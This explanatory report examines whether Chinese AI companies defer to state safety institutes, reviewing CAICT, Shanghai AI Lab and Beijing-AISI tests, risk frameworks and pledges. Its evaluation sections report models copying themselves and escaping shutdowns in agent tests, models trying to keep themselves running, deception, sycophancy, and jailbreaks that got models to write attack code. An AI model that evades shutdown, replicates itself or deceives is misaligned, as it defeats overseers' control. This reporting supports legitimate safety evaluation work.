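# Do Chinese AI companies defer to state institutes on frontier risk?

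## The institutes, the companies and what would count as deference

China has some of the world's most capable developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and a group of state-backed institutes that study what could go wrong with their models. The institutes test models, draft risk frameworks and bring companies and scientists together to talk about safety. They cannot punish companies, a power held by government regulators, whose AI rules have dealt mostly with what a chatbot may say. Companies may still change their plans because of an institute's conclusions, but outsiders can rarely see this. A company that attends an institute's conference or quotes its benchmark may do so for reasons unrelated to the institute's authority.

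Researchers most often study the nine developers that the research firm SemiAnalysis chose for a review of Chinese model releases, which is summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies that also build models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun are younger firms with AI as their main business. Their ties to the state differ. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a set of field reports from the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai.

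### Frontier risk, content compliance and the word anquan

Frontier risk is the danger of severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, or models escaping human control. For example, in August 2026 Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model. Once a company publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the company cannot withdraw the copies.

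Content compliance means meeting Chinese rules on what a public AI service may say. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to evaluate their services, and the evaluations focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Passing or failing on political content doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous in other ways, such as being an excellent hacking tool.

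The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and it appears in the terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity", as *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains. The paper is from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Paul Triolo, a contributor to the WAIC reports, writes that in China the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control, cyber operations or weapons of mass destruction, though he saw signs of change in 2026. His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and information control.

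The tests have the same ambiguity. Fangsheng, a testing platform run by one of the institutes, checks model outputs for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". It also apparently checks for "appeals for rights" by the AI, which Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, connect with fears of AI taking over. A company that announces a good anquan result may have shown that its model is polite, politically acceptable, hard to misuse, or some mixture of these, and readers can't tell which without the list of test items.

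"Controllable" (可控) is similarly ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 conference, notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She points to a less ambiguous term, "loss of control" (失控), which President Xi Jinping used in his speech there. It was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Arcesati still doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

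### The state institutes

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the institute closest to government. It is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and runs Fangsheng. It also has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry grouping, and Elmgren and Guest think this role probably gives it a high degree of influence over Chinese AI companies. However, CAICT invites companies to register for its tests, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes.

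The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) has government backing and exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. It builds the InternLM family of language models. It also maintains OpenCompass, a widely used platform for comparing models, and published SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons among other risks. Triolo considers it perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in the country because it trains large models itself. Training its own models also creates a conflict of interest, since the lab may end up judging its competitors. Triolo finds little public evidence that the lab has legal authority to demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

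The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is another government-backed institute that develops advanced models. Its larger contribution to safety has probably been hosting events. Its annual conference has included a forum on AI safety, and it is closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists. BAAI can invite companies to such events, but it cannot make them attend, let alone act on what the scientists conclude.

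The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) dates from September 2024. Its director is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. Singer and colleagues describe it as a safety institute for the Beijing municipality and say it appears to evaluate Chinese models. According to a profile on the website of Liu Chao Lab, at Beijing Normal University, the institute serves Beijing and shares its work with other provinces and cities. It does research and gives advice, while other city offices handle enforcement.

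China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The British and American governments announced their institutes in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park. Several Chinese panellists at BAAI's June 2024 conference spoke favourably of a Chinese equivalent. A month later a plenum of the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision system, without specifying which risks it meant. Singer and colleagues describe the following months as a period of rumour, in which groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to bid for the role of China's institute.

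The outcome, made public in Paris in February 2025, was a network that spared the government from choosing among them. A notice by the Institute for AI International Governance (2026), *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which also sits under MIIT
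- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi is a professor
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

No developer is among the founders, and neither is Beijing-AISI, although Zeng Yi himself appears among CnAISDA's experts.

CnAISDA uses an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). Its exact tie to the government was unclear, although an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had publicly confirmed government backing. Its main job is to represent China abroad. It tests no models, though several of its members do. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle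 for AI safety governance. That organisation was established in July 2026 with 29 founding countries. In the same week, CnAISDA held a closed meeting in Shanghai on evaluation and standards for more than 70 participants. It has survived, but as a platform for dialogue. It issues few judgements that a company could defer to, and it can affect companies only through its members.

### Regulators and private bodies

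The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of public AI services. MIIT also makes rules for the industry. Singer and colleagues list the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology among the bodies that have shaped Chinese AI regulation. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts most of the AI safety standards.

CAICT has no power to punish companies, but its parent ministry, MIIT, does have power over them, so a company may reasonably wonder whether an invitation from CAICT also reflects the ministry's wishes. The same doubt applies to AIIA, which MIIT guides. The lack of a formal order is therefore weaker evidence that a company chose freely when CAICT is involved than when BAAI is.

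Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, is not part of this structure. It convenes safety discussions, publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* and runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as an effort to evaluate models independently. It also works closely with the state side, and wrote a risk management framework jointly with Shanghai AI Lab. If a company changed course because of Concordia's own monitoring results, that would show the influence of outside experts, not of a state institute. A change made in response to the joint framework would be harder to classify.

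### Four degrees of involvement

Contact between an institute and a company can mean very different things, and a scale of four steps helps to keep them apart.

Passive testing means that an institute tests a company's public model without needing the company's agreement. Open weights make this easy. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published an analysis of the risks of various Chinese and foreign models, but appearing in it does not bring a developer, Chinese or foreign, under the lab's influence. Passive testing also produces warnings only after the weights are out. To affect the most important decision, whether to release them, an institute needs a copy beforehand, which it can get only through the company's consent or a regulator's order.

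Participation means that a company knowingly takes part in an institute's test, pledge, working group or dialogue, for example by registering for a CAICT evaluation or sending an engineer to a drafting meeting. This shows that the company sees some benefit in taking part, but it may require only a signature or a day's travel.

Adoption goes further, because the company uses an institute's benchmark, threshold or framework in its own work. A developer that reports a coding score using OpenCompass, which covers hundreds of benchmarks, adopts a way of measuring performance but no view about danger. Adopting a threshold does involve such a view if the threshold sets a capability level at which the company must act. Even then, using an institute's tool doesn't mean obeying the institute. Shanghai AI Lab ran some of its own risk tests on Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security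 Institute, but that doesn't mean it follows British policy.

A company defers to an institute when it changes its plans because of the institute's judgement, without a regulator requiring the change. The obvious examples are delaying a release, withholding a capability or adding a safeguard. A company worried about a model would also be deferring if it released the model because an institute had judged it safe.

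A company need not take these steps in order. It could sign every pledge without ever changing its plans, or quietly drop a feature after one phone call from a scientist it trusts, even if it had signed no pledges.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Each apparent sign of influence has at least four other possible explanations. The first to consider is that a regulator demanded it, since Graylin found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. This is hard to rule out because a demand may be informal, or a company may act early because it expects one. Lab leaders told Graylin in July 2026 that they faced no government pressure to close their weights. In the same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering export controls on advanced models, after meetings with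 major technology firms about restricting overseas access.

Companies also have a marketing motive. A high mark from a state body can reassure customers, and a warning about a model's risks can advertise its abilities. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) notes that when Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, it also published the model's scores on two tests of hacking skill. The company's caution may be sincere, but a wish for publicity could produce the same announcement.

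Chinese companies may also be copying foreign laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws, so a Chinese developer that restricts early access could be following their example rather than advice from institutes in Shanghai or Beijing. A company may also copy foreign practice indirectly, through an institute. The safety commitments that AIIA released in December 2024 closely resemble those that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that May, and a company that keeps such a commitment could be following either set.

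Finally, a company may reach its own conclusion. It knows its model better than any outsider, has run tests that nobody else has seen, and would bear much of the blame for a disaster. When a company and an institute agree, independent judgement is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, since two competent groups testing the same dangerous model ought to agree.

### A worked case: the delayed model

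Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on 1 March. It has given a state institute an early copy, and on 20 February the institute warns that the model can guide a novice through producing a dangerous pathogen. On 25 February the developer postpones the release by six weeks. The order of events suggests deference, but several other facts could strengthen that reading or rule it out.

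| Fact that comes to light | Effect on the case for deference |
|---|---|
| Managers had approved the launch on 19 February, and their order to stop cites the institute's warning | Strong support |
| The company's own tests had found the model acceptable, and it waited anyway | Strongest support: it put the institute's judgement above its own |
| The company's own testers had found the problem on 10 February and had already won a delay | Independent judgement; the institute only confirmed it |
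| An official at CAC or MIIT told the company to wait | A regulator's demand, even if the official relied on the institute's report |
| The company had adopted a rule, modelled on a foreign laboratory's, of holding back every new model for six weeks | Imitation; the warning made no difference |
| The company was short of computing power and could not have launched on 1 March | Coincidence |

Some cases are hard to classify even when all the facts are known. The institute might give the company its test questions, and the company might run them, get the same alarming answers as the institute did, and stop. The institute changed the decision, because the company would otherwise have gone ahead, but it did so by supplying evidence that the company judged for itself. This counts as deference under the definition used here, but it is a weaker form than if the company had trusted a conclusion it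 could not check.

A harder case is one in which the company waited because it expected MIIT to step in once CAICT had raised the alarm. Nobody gave an order, but the company was responding to the ministry's power, so calling this deference to CAICT would be misleading. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a hypothetical release of a dangerous Chinese model in which ministries get access first, trusted companies next and consumers only later. An institute might do all the testing in such an arrangement, and the companies' compliance would still be weak evidence of the institute's own standing.

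When a company delays a release after an institute's warning, outsiders will usually have only the dates and a press statement. They can compare the delay with the company's earlier releases and with what rivals that had received no warning did in the same weeks. They also need to look for cases in which an institute warned a company and it published as planned. A list of delays alone would omit those cases and so overstate how often companies listen.

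## State-run tests of company models

CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and Beijing-AISI have all tested Chinese companies' models and published the results, and some results were bad enough to give a developer reason to act. The published accounts do not describe a developer delaying, withdrawing or altering a model in response. Most of the tests needed no help from the companies. The main exception is CAICT's certificate programme, which companies have to sign up for.

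### How a CAICT evaluation works

CAICT tests in batches. It announces a list of categories and invites companies to register, then runs the tests, issues certificates and publicises the results. It planned to test the first batch of 2026 in June and July, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. AIIA helps CAICT recruit companies, and Ding thinks this partly explains why CAICT has kept publishing results while other Chinese safety benchmarks have lapsed. When he checked in mid-2025 for ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had not updated Flames, their test of models' values, since December 2023.

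The tests are meant for more than frontier developers. In the first batch of 2026, a company could register a coding model, a smartphone with AI functions, a platform for building models, or an agent that automates security work (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions). Many of the companies that register are therefore likely to be vendors that want something to show their customers.

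Shumei, a Chinese firm that sells content-moderation and fraud-control software, is one such vendor. In November 2026 it announced that its "guardrail", which filters a model's inputs and outputs, had earned an "excellent" grade from CAICT. The test covered six abilities, including moderating images and video, blocking attacks and labelling AI-generated content. In a promotional article on 中华网, *数美科技通过中国信通院多模态大模型安全审核能力评测* (2026), the firm said the grade showed that its moderation met a national-level standard, and it recommended the product to companies choosing a guardrail. The case shows that marketing is a motive for taking part in CAICT's own programme, but it is weak evidence of how Alibaba or DeepSeek would treat a bad grade, because Shumei is not a frontier developer.

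CAICT usually leaves out model names when it publishes results. For example, it reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to induce it. ChinAI relays this finding without the model's name, so readers can't check whether the developer fixed the problem.

Anonymous results protect the companies that score worst. Companies can advertise good scores and stay silent about bad ones, so customers hear mainly about successes. CAICT cannot punish companies, and by not naming them it also gives up public embarrassment, one of the few ways it could pressure them. It may give companies their own scores privately, and a company may then quietly fix its model. Outsiders could confirm the fix only by comparing the scores of successive versions, which would require CAICT to say which score belongs to which model.

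### What CAICT has measured since 2024

The first version of CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, from April 2024, was broad and included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", topics much closer to loss of control than to content compliance. CAICT then released results every quarter. For the last quarter of 2024, it tested seven language models and nine models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. The tests included attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into a model's input to make it misbehave.

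The published results then became narrower. The results for the first quarter of 2025, which CAICT released that May, covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. In CAICT's governance report later that year, all 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Ding had read only part of the report when he wrote ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, and he found no other results from the benchmark in that part.

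Ding first concluded that the benchmark had narrowed to little more than hallucination, but he corrected himself in 2026 after finding that CAICT had also tested coding models in detail. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, also describes the 2025 results as limited to hallucination and the security of coding models. The published results no longer included the questions about power and hostility to humans, but CAICT was still studying one frontier risk, that models could help with cyberattacks.

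According to AI Safety in China, CAICT said in a November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones look more at whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. The same report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

Version 2.0 of the benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, was supposed to change this. CAICT kept its existing categories for content, resistance to attacks and applications, and added three more:

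- frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
- safety of agents and of the platforms that run them

CAICT has tested at least one type of AI agent, those that run on a user's own device. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, these agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. A test of chatbot answers alone would have missed these failures to refuse.

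For the third quarter of 2026, CAICT tested 26 models for sycophancy, which means giving up accuracy or principle to please the user. The models were sycophantic 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst 25.5% of the time, according to 钛媒体's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese business news site. Fourteen models exceeded 10%, eleven stayed below 5%, and one fell in between. Some developers have evidently dealt with sycophancy much better than others, but the item doesn't identify them.

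Neither round covered deception, loss of control or misuse in dangerous domains. Sycophancy resembles deception in that a model may make a claim despite having evidence against it, but CAICT's frontier category concerns more serious behaviour. The tests of coding models that CAICT offered for the summer of 2026 overlap with dangerous misuse, at least on hacking. In the spring, AI Safety in China noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only a subset of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would systematically test the rest. So far CAICT appears to have planned frontier tests more than it has run them, which limits how far companies could defer to its judgement even if they wanted to.

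### The coding-model test of July 2025

CAICT's most detailed published work on a frontier risk is its test of 15 coding models. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Z.ai's GLM models and two were from DeepSeek. CAICT released ratings in July 2025 and the full results that November.

The testers looked both for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. They gave the models three kinds of task:

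- **Writing code from a description in words.** People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. When the testers used advanced techniques to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- **Rewriting existing code.** The models resisted malicious requests only 53.7% of the time.
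- **Explaining code in words.** The models made errors, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse to be lower.

CAICT rated one of the 15 models a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Z.ai and DeepSeek made only six of the models, so at least five of the 11 rated medium or high were Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba therefore had reason to pay attention to the results even if neither of the high-risk models was its own.

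Neither ChinAI nor AI Safety in China reports who supplied the models, but AI Safety in China describes all 15 as open-source, so CAICT could have downloaded them without asking anyone. The selection also looks more like a survey of public models than a set of submissions, since a company that wanted a certificate would have little reason to enter nine models at once. This evidence is only circumstantial, and even if CAICT downloaded the models itself, it could still have discussed the results with their makers.

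The two newsletters report no response from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai either. A developer could have trained its next coding model to refuse more requests for malware without mentioning CAICT, and it would have had time to start in the four months between the ratings and the full report. But there is no published evidence that any company did, and a company that did would have had an incentive to advertise it.

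### Companies that help to run the tests

Some companies help the state test other companies' models. CAICT and Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, jointly examined DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to ChinAI, they found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". The worry is that a model's reasoning may contain unacceptable content even when its answer is acceptable.

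Ant knowingly participated in this test, but DeepSeek may not have. The two testers used the full-size version of R1, which they could run without DeepSeek's help because it had published the weights in January 2025. The result also mainly concerns content compliance. If DeepSeek later removed problematic content from R1's reasoning, Chinese content rules would explain the change at least as well as deference to CAICT.

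In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an MIIT body separate from CAICT, went further by recruiting companies and experts to jointly build a benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform to support compliance.

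The planned benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to cover 31 specific risks across them, using automated stress tests and human oversight. Chen says the aims include controlling hallucinations and data leaks and stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Loss of control is not one of the six dimensions, though it could still appear among the 31 risks, for instance under value alignment. The centre's list also has no frontier category, which CAICT, a sister institute, had added five months earlier.

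Joint design also makes it harder to tell who influences whom. A company that helps write a benchmark can argue for tests its models will pass and against tests that would be expensive or embarrassing. It also learns early what the ministry's experts care about. If its models later do well, the reason may be the institute's influence on the company's training or the company's influence on the test.

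The clearest example of a test leading to a repair involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that no Chinese developer owned. It spread quickly in China in early 2026 and prompted a series of official security warnings. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a flaw in it and published a patch, according to AI Safety in China. AIIA meanwhile ran security tests focused on the cloud companies that host such agents. CAICT can therefore fix a problem when it does the engineering itself, but with a company's model it has to persuade the company to do the work.

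### Shanghai AI Lab's green, yellow and red zones

CAICT's ratings say how risky a model is. The framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025 also says what a developer should do about it. It has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line serves as an early warning that a model could contribute to one. The lines divide models into three zones:

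| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as normal and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control who gets access |
| Red | Suspend development or deployment until the risk is adequately reduced |

To decide where the lines lie, the framework's users consider the setting in which people deploy a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. For hacking, they would consider a malicious user with some knowledge, the model's tools and internet access, and its skill at coding and reasoning.

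The lab applied the framework to 18 models in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Eight were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Seven months later, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven risk areas. Its main list had 13 models. Eight were again Chinese, but they came from six companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai.

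| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Update in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | Models had limited success in 17 new, harder scenarios |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models were markedly more persuasive than earlier models |
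| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Flawed training data made models dishonest in unrelated areas, even at 1–5% of the total |
| Uncontrolled AI research, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe shortcuts as they gathered memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Most models tried to keep themselves running, but few did so effectively |
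| Collusion between agents | Tested, but not assigned a zone | None |

No model reached a red zone in July 2025, so the framework did not call for any developer to stop. Most of the models tested were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which meant they should have had stronger safeguards and controlled access. However, all eight Chinese models had open weights, so a developer that accepted the lab's judgement could have applied these measures only to its online service or its next model. The yellow zone also gives a company little help in deciding which model to hold back when it includes most of those on the market.

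The lab's results also quickly became a poor guide for companies building new models. In February 2026, the lab still judged the threat of advanced autonomous cyberattacks to be low at the level of capability at the time. By August, Z.ai was warning about the hacking skill of its own GLM-5.3.

One of the February experiments shows both the value of the lab's work and the difficulty of acting on it. The testers ran each model as an agent and told it to keep an online service available. An automated process kept shutting down copies of the service. The agent could start more copies in the same place, where the process would shut them down too, or escape the shutdowns by setting up a separate deployment.

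DeepSeek-V3-0324 started new copies of itself in 90% of runs and escaped in 50%. Only one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped more often, at 70%. The agents had orders to keep the service alive, so the test shows that some models would copy themselves without asking when an ordinary-sounding task seemed to require it, not that they would do so for their own reasons. The DeepSeek version tested dated from March 2025, and the company had released newer ones by the time the finding came out.

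Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have drawn out everything the models could do, and that in some areas they used benchmark scores instead of studying how much a model helps a person cause harm. A company could reasonably take the results seriously and still decide that its own tests were better.

The lab says it used the developers' online interfaces to test all the closed models in July 2025. It ran most of the open ones on its own machines, but used online interfaces for DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama model. It chose only models available by 10 July 2025, and the February list likewise contains only models available by 31 January 2026. Two of the Chinese models on the February list, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, had closed weights, but both companies sell online access to their models, so an ordinary customer account would have been enough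 to test them.

There is little sign that the developers cooperated. The February acknowledgements describe the work as a collaboration between the lab's departments and thank several individuals and Concordia AI, but mention no developer. Companies might have helped anonymously, but the lab had no obvious need for their help, even to test remedies. It retrained one small Qwen model itself and reduced by 62% the extent to which arguments could sway it. Whether developers adopted the framework themselves is a separate question that depends on their pledges and published policies.

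### Beijing-AISI and BAAI

Beijing-AISI names the models when it publishes their scores. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models across 94 kinds of risk. Ten were Chinese models from Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Its authors are affiliated with Beijing-AISI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related research bodies, and none is affiliated with an AI company.

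The benchmark's section on catastrophic and existential risks covers seven topics, including self-replication, mass harm and the pursuit of power. The testers described a scenario, asked the model how it would respond, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether the answer was unsafe. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers 12% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 63%. Most models did badly on loss of control and on encouraging people to hand over too much of their own judgement. This method measures what a model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

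The scores for Chinese models are easier to interpret in the section on industry, which covers tests for harmful answers in eight fields such as finance and healthcare. Under ordinary questioning, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers 0.8% of the time, while V3.2-Speciale, a version DeepSeek had optimised for long reasoning, did so 19% of the time. With jailbreaks, the rates rose to 13% and 39% respectively. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that pursuing better reasoning can make models less safe. The comparison would give DeepSeek a specific reason to retrain Speciale or restrict access to it.

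Publishing scores by model name also lets readers see when an improvement cannot be due to the test. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 gave harmful answers to 12.7% of the jailbreak prompts in the industry section, and its successor K2.5 to only 1.8%. Moonshot had already released K2.5 when Beijing-AISI tested both models, so it must have made the improvement for other reasons. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed hardly changed between versions 1.6 and 1.8, which each gave harmful answers to about 6% of the prompts.

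BAAI has built a testing platform, FlagSafe, but has published less about companies' models. It launched the platform in May 2026 with universities and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026), which calls BAAI by its Chinese name, Zhiyuan. FlagSafe has tools for attacking models, defending them and studying their internal workings. The announcement lists no company among the partners and gives no test results. A developer could use such tools without telling BAAI.

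### Testing without the developer's help

American officials have also tested Chinese models, so a state test alone does not show that a company defers to the state that ran it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models under a presidential plan requiring it to study leading Chinese models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

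CAISI later explained how it carries out such tests. It published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. They followed Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the mathematics tests, used a prompt written by Z.ai, which they cite to the model's public page. They also reproduced some of the scores that Z.ai had reported. None of this required Z.ai's help, because the material was public.

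In the same assessment, CAISI measured the full abilities of Anthropic and OpenAI models by testing versions without the outer layer of safeguards that the companies place around their public products. Ordinary customers cannot get these versions, so the developers presumably provided them, which would be evidence of cooperation. Early copies of unreleased models would be similar evidence. The model lists in Shanghai AI Lab's two reports contain no such evidence, because every model on them was already available to the public.

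CAISI warns that a developer's own service might give different results from the downloaded weights, especially on safeguards, because the company can add filters that do not come with the weights. An institute that wants to judge the whole product can pay for access like any other customer.

Because many bodies can test the same models, it is hard to tell which of them a company has listened to. In 2025, CAICT and CAISI both found that Chinese models gave in too easily when someone tried to get around their safeguards. A year later, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with jailbreaks. The tests are too different to show whether safeguards improved. If Z.ai did strengthen them, it may have been responding to CAICT's tests of four of its models, to the American criticism of DeepSeek, or to customers' requests. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten further tasks,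 where it had to work as an agent and turn a known software flaw into an attack. CAICT had warned about this kind of work in 2025, when it said that coding models could make cyberattacks autonomous.

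## Pledges, risk frameworks and dialogues

Seven of the nine leading Chinese developers have signed a safety pledge that CAICT drafted. These signatures are better evidence of participation than most test results, because a company has to consent before its name can go on a pledge. The pledge commits the developers to testing their models and disclosing their safety measures, but it doesn't require them to hold back a model that turns out to be too dangerous.

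### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promises to decide in advance how much severe risk from a model would be intolerable, explain how it chose this threshold, and give examples of situations that would cross it. It also promises to check how close its models are to the threshold and set out what it will do if one reaches it.

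A company may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. Signatories were supposed to publish all of this as a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

AIIA published its own pledge in December 2024, and an English text is in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Signatories promise to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and pursue frontier safety research. The closest provision to a threshold is a promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines". The pledge does not require companies to publish their baselines or relate them to severe risks, and it sets no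 consequence for a model that fails to meet them.

The promise on frontier research commits companies to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements in frontier applications", such as agents and robots, and to share their findings with the public. This arguably includes loss of control, but only as a subject to study, with no link to release decisions.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
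|---|---|---|
| Testing | Throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Before each release or update, with attention to fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Set out with reasons and examples | Baselines that each company defines for itself |
| When a model crosses a threshold | A plan made in advance, and no deployment if safeguards fall short | General processes for identifying and reducing risks |
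| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Data and infrastructure | Security for unreleased weights | Detailed promises on poisoned data, encryption, penetration tests and emergencies |
| Role of government | Companies consider official test results and share sensitive details with their home government | None specified |

The Chinese commitments share some wording with the Seoul commitments, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired them. He suggests that the drafters may have left out red lines because Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. Unfamiliarity with the idea is a less likely reason, because Chinese and foreign scientists had agreed on a statement about red lines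 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, nine months before AIIA published its pledge.

On paper, the Seoul commitments, which foreign governments sponsored, promise more attention to Chinese state evaluators than AIIA's domestic pledge does (see the last row of the table). Under the Seoul commitments, a company should take account, where appropriate, of evaluations by its home government or by bodies that government considers suitable, which for a Chinese signatory could include CAICT. AIIA's signatories made no such promise, even though CAICT drafted their pledge and runs its own tests.

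### Who signed, and who did not

Sixteen organisations signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at the summit. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among them. More names were added in February 2025, and the later signatories included the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The total had reached 20 by September 2025, according to CAICT's January 2026 governance report.

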